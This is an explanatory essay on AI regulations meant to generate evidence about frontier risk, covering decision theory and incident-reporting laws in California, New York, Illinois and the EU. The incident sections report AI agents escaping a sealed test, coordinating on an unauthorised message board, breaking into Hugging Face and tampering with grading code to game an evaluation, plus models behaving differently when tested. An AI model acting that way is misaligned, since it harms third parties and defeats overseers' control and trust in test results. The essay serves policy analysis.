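# Regulation Designed to Generate Information About AI Risk

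## What these rules are and why they are proposed for AI

An information-generating rule is a legal requirement whose main purpose is to produce knowledge for later decisions. Medicines law has several. One requires companies that sell a drug to pass on reports of side effects, because the trials before approval are too small to catch the rare ones. A financial regulator may change a trading rule for some shares and not others to compare the two groups. A legislature may give a statute an expiry date so that it has to review the results. These rules still require people to act, for example by filing a report, running a test or voting again, but the action matters less than what someone learns from it.

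Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written such rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. The laws are motivated by frontier risk, the chance that these models cause very large harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Experts disagree about how large that chance is. The rules are an attempt to legislate despite this disagreement, and perhaps to narrow it.

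### Neighbouring kinds of rule

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Rules designed to generate information about AI risk are process rules.

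Some AI policy proposals are substantive too. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models and cloud companies to check who their customers were (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A draft bill under negotiation in the US Senate in September 2026 goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government stop a release (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

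Nutrition labels are mostly for shoppers, and some other disclosure laws publish data mainly to put pressure on firms. The standard American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after the Bhopal gas disaster. Industrial sites report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Neighbours, journalists and investors can then shame a polluter into cutting emissions, even if no regulator ever writes a better rule.

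Real statutes mix these purposes. A rough test is whether the law names someone who must read the information and use it to make a decision. The engrossed text (a late draft) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passes because, from 2029, it requires a state agency to send the legislature a yearly report with aggregated information about incidents and any changes the agency recommends to the act. California's equivalent is weaker because its findings are only advisory. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report annually on whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. Earlier drafts gave the state's Attorney General power to rewrite those definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the legislature removed that power.

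### The evidence dilemma

The case for applying such rules to AI starts from what an international panel of 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may adopt a bad rule, but if they wait for evidence, they may allow a harm that a rule would have prevented. If AI capabilities leap suddenly, that harm could be impossible to mitigate by the time the evidence arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested at the time of the veto, gives this dilemma as the reason to look for mechanisms that generate evidence.

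The dilemma is sharper for some AI risks than for others. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, researchers had already documented plenty of harm from scams, fake intimate images and biased outputs. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was partial, and experts read it so differently that some expected society-wide harm within months while others thought it was decades away. Some of that uncertainty has since gone. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Waiting can't settle the question for the worst outcomes, however, because the conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe that ideally nobody ever sees, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy,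 observed.

Developers hold most of the evidence about AI risk. They know the most about what their models can do, they see how customers use them, and they run models internally that outsiders don't know exist. Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the companies' own documents to argue that risks had grown since the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

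Companies published all of that by choice, and they can also choose not to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which Casper and colleagues attribute to its public relations interests. They also note that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers they notice, because those records could be used against them in court. Without a duty to document these dangers, companies never create some of the evidence.

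### Why thin evidence may be a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues were responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, several of which had been used to argue against SB 1047. They first argue that policymakers can't take the existing evidence at face value. A language model's subtler associations are hard to measure, unlike its openly prejudiced output, so a policy based on measurements will miss them. A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew. And much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would bind. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

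Anyone who demands strong evidence before accepting any rule is therefore relying on parties with little reason to supply it. Proponents think a legislature that doesn't understand a risk has a legitimate but not decisive reason to delay substantive rules such as bans, because it may ban the wrong things. They consider the same ignorance a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, testing and reporting give the government the information it lacks. If those rules are too broad, some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

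They list 15 regulatory goals on this basis. Some are familiar, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and risk assessments by independent outsiders. Less familiar ones would have developers register frontier systems with the government, even if they never meant to release them, and record how much computing power they use and where it is located. Another would let courts compare a defendant's safety documentation with that of rival developers, which would give each firm a reason not to have the least documentation. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 in place and five more partly in place. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

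The claim that process rules impose almost no burden is the weak step in the argument. It is true of a registration form, but an independent assessment of a frontier model needs skilled people, access and time. For a developer racing a competitor, the time will be the greatest burden. I think most readers would agree that the asymmetry remains, but its size has to be estimated for each rule.

Casper and colleagues give historical examples of arguments for delaying action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper prints these two statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, with the subjects blacked out, and invites readers to guess which is which.

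Bommasani and colleagues describe what tobacco and oil companies knew about the harm their products caused. Studies had tied smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was one line on the packet. In 1968, the oil industry's trade body received a report it had commissioned, which linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and described a 25% increase in carbon dioxide concentration by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative.

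Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share these motives, and the record gives no grounds for assuming it. Cigarette makers already had the answer in their files, so requiring them to hand over documents would have revealed most of the necessary information. An AI developer may not know whether its model could help someone build a weapon until someone tests it, so rules for AI have to ensure that evidence is produced as well as released.

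### Waiting for proof of marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants a much stronger case before new rules are adopted. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing technology, such as a search engine, already poses. He argues that decades of law on computer systems already apply to AI, and that rules that ignore marginal risk tend to fail or even weaken security, as attempts to put backdoors into cryptography did. He also cites past false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far stronger models were then in public use for years with little visible effect on security threats.

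Casado has an interest here and is open about it, telling a conference that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias (Fortune, 2024). That doesn't make the argument wrong, but its factual premise is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2024, Casado could fairly write that talk of marginal risk rested on research questions and hypotheticals, but Ziosi lists intrusions that actually happened.

Like Casado, Bommasani and colleagues tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they treat the inconclusive evidence as grounds for rules that would produce more. They disagree with Casado about whether that evidence will emerge without such rules. Casado asks for thorough research on marginal risk but proposes no way to get the data from the companies that hold it. A defender could answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published those warnings about their own models even though no American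 statute required it. That is a fair point, but it is weaker if firms cut corners when a rival is close behind, and Transformer argues that they do, citing reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, took a position between these two, asking for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues called its four milestones, which included a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. They also complained that five of its authors had not disclosed industry ties. But the essay applied its high standard only to highly committal policy, and the California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, later favoured public disclosure, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and reporting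 of harmful events. By mid-2025 the two sides more or less agreed on information-generating rules.

The essay's final milestone was a blueprint that sets out in advance which policies fit which conditions. Transformer likened this to the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies had adopted, which require certain protections if a model has a certain dangerous capability. People who doubt the risks and people who worry about them can both accept such commitments, because the protections are required only if the capability appears. However, someone has to keep testing models for that capability.

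### Objections

Reporting duties cost money, and a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. a16z has argued that campaigns for AI oversight bring together idealists and opportunists who know that heavier rules protect their market share. The Trump administration has made a related complaint about state laws. In an order summarised in the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, it warns that start-ups in particular would struggle to satisfy 50 different regimes. Bommasani and colleagues share some of the concern and caution against burdens that favour incumbents. Casper and colleagues reply that the more onerous measures they list, such as risk assessments, are ones the leading developers have already promised to take. This answers the cost objection for those developers but not for newcomers.

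The American laws deal with the problem by exempting smaller developers and models. Most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This spares start-ups but produces less evidence about risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

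Some in industry also fear that the information gathered will later be used to justify restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reasonably reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. Even so, a company that expects its reports to be used against it will report as little as the wording of the rules allows.

Critics on the other side object that disclosure takes the place of action. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies for enforcement on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough." Tobacco is a precedent for this worry too. Weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger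 state efforts, so a modest disclosure law blocked more than it achieved. Congress has been considering a law with the same structure for AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal that one safety group said does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Rules that generate information are easiest to defend when they leave lawmakers free to act on what they learn.

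### The laws that now apply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is the clearest AI example of this type of regulation. Ziosi says it aims to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence to inform future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. A year earlier, Singer and Phillips-Robins had called its contents "evidence-generating transparency measures." These sources are sympathetic to the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report, on which the law draws, and the November 2026 Carnegie report. But the free-market American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes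 faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 53 isn't purely informational, since a company that publishes a safety framework must then obey it.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of risk assessments, report certain serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same template and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted its version in July 2026. Its main addition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is yearly audits by independent third parties from 2028, a requirement that California dropped from its bill before passage. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models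 must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the US, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on what its title calls a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System."

These laws use only some of the available tools. Incident reporting collects accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits, and sometimes of near misses that could have led to serious harm. Required evaluations test what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In staged deployment, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.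 Financial regulators have run randomised trials in which a new rule covers only shares chosen by chance. Wildlife and river agencies use adaptive management, choosing each year's action partly to test competing models of how the ecosystem works. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which gives lawmakers an occasion to review what they have learned.

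## When information is worth its cost

All of these tools have drawbacks. Incident reports take up staff time, tests delay releases, and a randomised trial withholds the better rule from half the firms. In decision theory, a standard way to judge whether information is worth such drawbacks is to compare the decision someone would make with it to the one they would make without it.

### The formula

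Suppose a regulator has to choose between several actions without knowing how dangerous a technology is. With no further evidence, it should pick the action with the best expected result, which is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is. If it can see a test result first, it can pick the best action for each result separately. The value of information is the expected result when the choice follows the evidence, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it:

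V = Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) · max<sub>a</sub> E(U(a) | e) − max<sub>a</sub> E(U(a))

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a possible test result, P(e) is the probability of that result, and E(U(a)) is the expected result of the action, with or without knowledge of *e*.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that V is never negative if the evidence is free. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*. V is zero if every possible result would lead the decider to the same action, though the evidence may still be worth something to somebody else, such as an insurer setting a premium.

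The proof rests on assumptions that matter for regulation. One is that running the test doesn't change the thing being tested. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. Another is that the decision-maker will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action, which nobody can promise a legislature will do.

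### A strict rule or a lax one

In an example with invented numbers, a strict rule for frontier models costs 10 whether the risk is high or low, mostly because it delays products. A lax rule costs nothing if the risk is low and 200 if it is high. The lax rule's expected cost is therefore 200 times the probability of high risk, so the strict rule is better when that probability exceeds 5%.

A regulator who puts the probability of high risk at 10% will choose the strict rule, at a cost of 10. With perfect information, the regulator would need the strict rule only in the 10% of cases where the risk is high, so the expected cost would fall to 1 and the information would be worth 9.

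Real tests are worse than that. Suppose a test raises an alarm 60% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low. After an alarm, the probability of high risk rises to 40% and the regulator keeps the strict rule. With no alarm, the probability drops to 4.7%, just under the threshold, and the regulator switches to the lax rule. Alarms occur 15% of the time, so the strict rule contributes 1.5 to the expected cost. The lax rule contributes 8, because the test misses 40% of the high-risk cases. The total is 9.5, only 0.5 less than without the test, so the test isn't worth running if it costs more than 0.5.

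| Starting probability of high risk | Choice without the test | Choice after an alarm | Choice after no alarm | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Lax | Lax | Lax | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5% | Either | Strict | Lax | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 10% | Strict | Strict | Lax | 9 | 0.5 |
| 20% | Strict | Strict | Strict | 8 | 0 |

The same test is worth nothing to someone who starts at 0.1% or 20%, because neither result would change their choice. It has value only to people who start between about 0.9% and 10.6%, and is most valuable at 5%, where the two rules look equally good. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to run a test even if they agree on its accuracy.

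A test that is worthless to the person at 20% when run once can become useful when repeated. One quiet result leaves that person at 10%, but a second, if its errors are independent of the first's, would lower the probability to 4.7% and change the choice. Someone at 0.1% would need three alarms in a row to change theirs. Casper and colleagues defend process rules on roughly these grounds, as a foundation for better-informed decisions later. That's reasonable, but only if the later results are independent, because ten tests that all miss the same problems are not much better than one.

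Improving the test can matter more than repeating it. For the regulator at 10%, eliminating every false alarm would raise the test's value from 0.5 to 1.4, while detecting 90% of high-risk cases instead of 60% would raise it to 6.2. Better detection adds more value here because a wrong lax rule does much more harm than an unnecessary strict one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that false alarms may lead people to stop trusting the test and ignore it when a real danger appears, an effect the example leaves out.

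The largest problem with applying this calculation to frontier risk is that nobody agrees on the cost of a wrong lax rule, set here at 200. If that cost were 20,000, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. A regulator who starts with a 10% probability of high risk should then relax the rule only after a result that is more than 220 times as probable under low risk as under high risk, and it is hard to imagine a safety test that good. This may be part of why people who expect a catastrophe to be enormous are so little reassured by tests that find nothing.

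### Keeping a choice open

The example gives the regulator a single decision. In practice, the regulator can often decide later, when it knows more, unless it has already done something it can't undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, gave the standard account of what this flexibility is worth in decisions about wild land. Clearing a forest can't be undone, so a government that preserves it for now can still choose later. Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping such a choice open while learning.

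The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold something precious, such as useful genetic material. If the government preserves the forest throughout, it is worth 320 if it does hold something precious and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it at first and then clearing it yields 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and then preserving or clearing as appropriate, is worth 230 on average, and the difference of 40 is the quasi-option value.

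*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes quasi-option value as a conditional value of information. It exists only if the decision-maker delays the irreversible step, because after that step new information can't change the decision. It also depends on learning something during the delay. As the OECD chapter notes, there is nothing to gain from waiting if the ignorance can't be resolved.

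Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the value of waiting to learn more is never negative, but that the benefits of going ahead can still outweigh it, so waiting isn't always the better choice.

Delaying regulation can also have irreversible consequences. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) explains that firms cannot recover the money they spend complying with a pollution rule, even if the pollutant turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before regulating. But damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, so there is also a reason to regulate before the evidence is complete. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that, when both effects are present, more uncertainty can raise or lower the best initial level of emissions. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that studies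 often find the effect of unrecoverable spending to be larger, but that this result should be re-examined where an avoidable tipping point could trigger permanent damage.

Both effects apply to AI. A catastrophe would be permanent by definition, and a society may be unable to withdraw a system that schools and companies have come to depend on. But delay can also cause permanent losses, since a patient who dies while a regulator holds back a useful medical system can't benefit from it later. People who count only one of these kinds of loss can use irreversibility to justify the policy they already preferred.

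### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether delay helps also depends on where the knowledge comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models an economy that can adopt a new technology sector by sector. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and a sector that adopts it may be unable to abandon it. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is usually best to adopt slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. In the model, if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Its harmful uses grow more powerful along with its good ones, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

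In that model, society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only in use, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. Ignoring discounting, its expected benefit exceeds its expected damage as long as the chance of harm is below 25%. If a first period of full use would reveal the harm and society could then stop, the technology is worth trying when the chance of harm is as high as 40%, because society would use it in the second period only if it had proved harmless.

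Gans finds that if society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it, an optimist should adopt it more cautiously than if stopping were possible, while a mild pessimist may still want a limited trial.

So the disagreement is mostly about facts, as Fisher and Hanemann had seen in the debate about land. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing it. They also asked how much development the information requires. If a small trial reveals as much as a full release, the need to learn justifies only the small trial. Some information about frontier AI can be gathered before release, and some can't. A laboratory can test whether a model is able to write an exploit, but it can't observe how millions of students will change their habits once they have a chatbot.

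*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and considers a firm that knows more than its regulator and doesn't bear all of the harm it might cause. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A firm with private reasons for worry can still scale up more slowly than the cap allows. The proof assumes that the regulator can calculate its own best path and enforce the cap perfectly, which would be hard for any agency dealing with frontier models.

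Time can provide protection as well as knowledge, but only if researchers use it productively. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on their productivity, using a scenario based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A lab would need at least 17 months with all its computing power on safety research to keep the risk of catastrophe under a fixed monthly ceiling, and the scenario allows 30 months for development as a whole. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the lab would need 34 months and couldn't meet both limits. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the regulator has to set the limits before learning what it is.

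### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects all of these strategies. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the technology's effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's line to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions change more slowly than technology does, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

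Collingridge's dilemma adds to the evidence dilemma the problem that the power to act shrinks as knowledge grows. Suppose the regulator in the two-rule example starts with the lax rule, and the cost of switching to the strict one rises from 10 to 250 over five years. Proof that the risk is high would by then be worth nothing, because the harm of 200 would be less than the cost of preventing it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the same point about an automated stock trading tool that many firms use. Regulators may have to deal with a flaw in the tool before they fully understand it, because a better-informed response could come too late to work.

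Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless and argued for governance that adapts to new evidence. Regulators can try to get the knowledge earlier, which is what most information-generating rules are for, or they can try to keep the technology easy to change for longer. Gans suggests public funding for several different approaches to AI, so that society has an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. In nuclear power, military criteria drove early choices, and the industry found it hard to switch to designs that might have been safer.

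### What has to hold before anyone can learn from a rule

An information-generating rule is worth its cost only if it meets all four of these conditions: it collects data on the right thing, the data are reported honestly, they arrive in time, and someone can act on them.

It is hard to design a test that measures the right thing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* describes a test meant to show whether a model can do original security research, but which would measure only whether it can exploit a weakness. The paper recommends starting with the decision the test should inform, then working back to the test. Testers can also choose the wrong setting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools.

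Misleading data can be worse than no data. Suppose developers learn to game the test in the example, so that it raises an alarm only 10% of the time whatever the risk, and therefore provides no information. A regulator who initially puts the risk at 10% and still believes the old detection rate will relax the rule after every quiet result. The average cost will then be 19, compared with 10 if there were no test. Results can also be misleading through no fault of the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being evaluated and to behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

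How soon the data must arrive depends on how quickly the decision becomes hard to change. Yearly reports may be enough for a harm that develops slowly. But Illinois's yearly incident reports don't start until 2029, which is a long wait if AI capabilities keep growing at their recent pace.

Finally, someone must be both able and willing to act on the information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that other priorities can override an accurate evaluation, and a developer close behind a rival has many such priorities. The law may also fail to grant the power to act. SB 53, for example, makes California's yearly review of the law's definitions advisory.

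## Incident reporting

Airlines, drug companies and banks have reported incidents for decades, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU now require frontier AI developers to do the same. Learning from an incident takes six steps. Someone has to notice the event, compare it with a legal definition and decide to file a report. An agency then has to pick out the reports that matter, find the causes and publish the lessons. Information can be lost at any step. For example, the best-known AI incident so far fell outside the definition in California's law.

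### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed, but the models reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that two models escaped, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

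OpenAI itself disclosed the event, published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) added substantial detail to the first accounts. OpenAI had been running many copies of its models as agents, each working through a long task on its own. About 1,200 of these agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test, and less at stealing the answers.

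Those details affect what a regulator should learn. If two models escaped a test environment, the obvious remedy is a stronger barrier. If hundreds of agents coordinated first, developers also need to monitor what agents write to each other, and they may need to rethink tests that give agents a reason to look for the scoring rules.

The break-in also raises the problem of detection. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. Reporting deadlines can't help with an incident the developer hasn't noticed, because they start to run only once it is discovered. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for how thoroughly they must look.

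Companies disclosed other incidents more slowly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

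### What triggers a report

Under SB 53, developers must report any "critical safety incident." The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
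- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

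The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the draft that senators considered in May. The EU wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems of all kinds. DLA Piper (2025) describes it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that the EU's AI Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised.

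Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code sets a reporting deadline of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

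| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident with one of four harmful results |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
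| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Regular summary | Yearly from 2027, anonymised totals | Yearly from 2028, totals and proposed changes to the law | Yearly from 2029, totals and proposed changes to the law | None required by Article 55 |
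| Largest fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, singles out New York's shorter deadline as the difference. The event that starts the clock may matter more than the number of hours. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It therefore can't hold back its findings until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI did in Australia. California's clock starts on "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigators reach a conclusion.

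### Why California did not require a report

California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The decision is understandable because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Deception of the developer is the only trigger that doesn't require any harm, and whether it applied was more debatable. The agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. OpenAI has also said, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, which isn't the same as designing it to provoke deception. But someone would still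 have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely acted without permission, and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Experts disagree about the second point even when they have all the facts.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. A reporting rule with this threshold won't capture most near misses, which are the events a regulator can learn from before anyone gets hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model had acted autonomously in a way no user requested. The break-in would have been much more likely to meet that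 test, which didn't require injury.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The word "could" means it would include near misses. Constantin calls the definition narrow. It would not cover agents tampering with their own developer's computers, as happened on July 19, because that doesn't compromise another organisation.

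An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI may want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder its competitors. OpenAI has said its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and a smaller rival would find them harder to afford. This is a reason to check what the proposal would cost other firms, but a weak reason to keep a reporting threshold that the break-in did not meet.

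### What Europe required

OpenAI also disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that the break-in was reportable, since it arguably caused none of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

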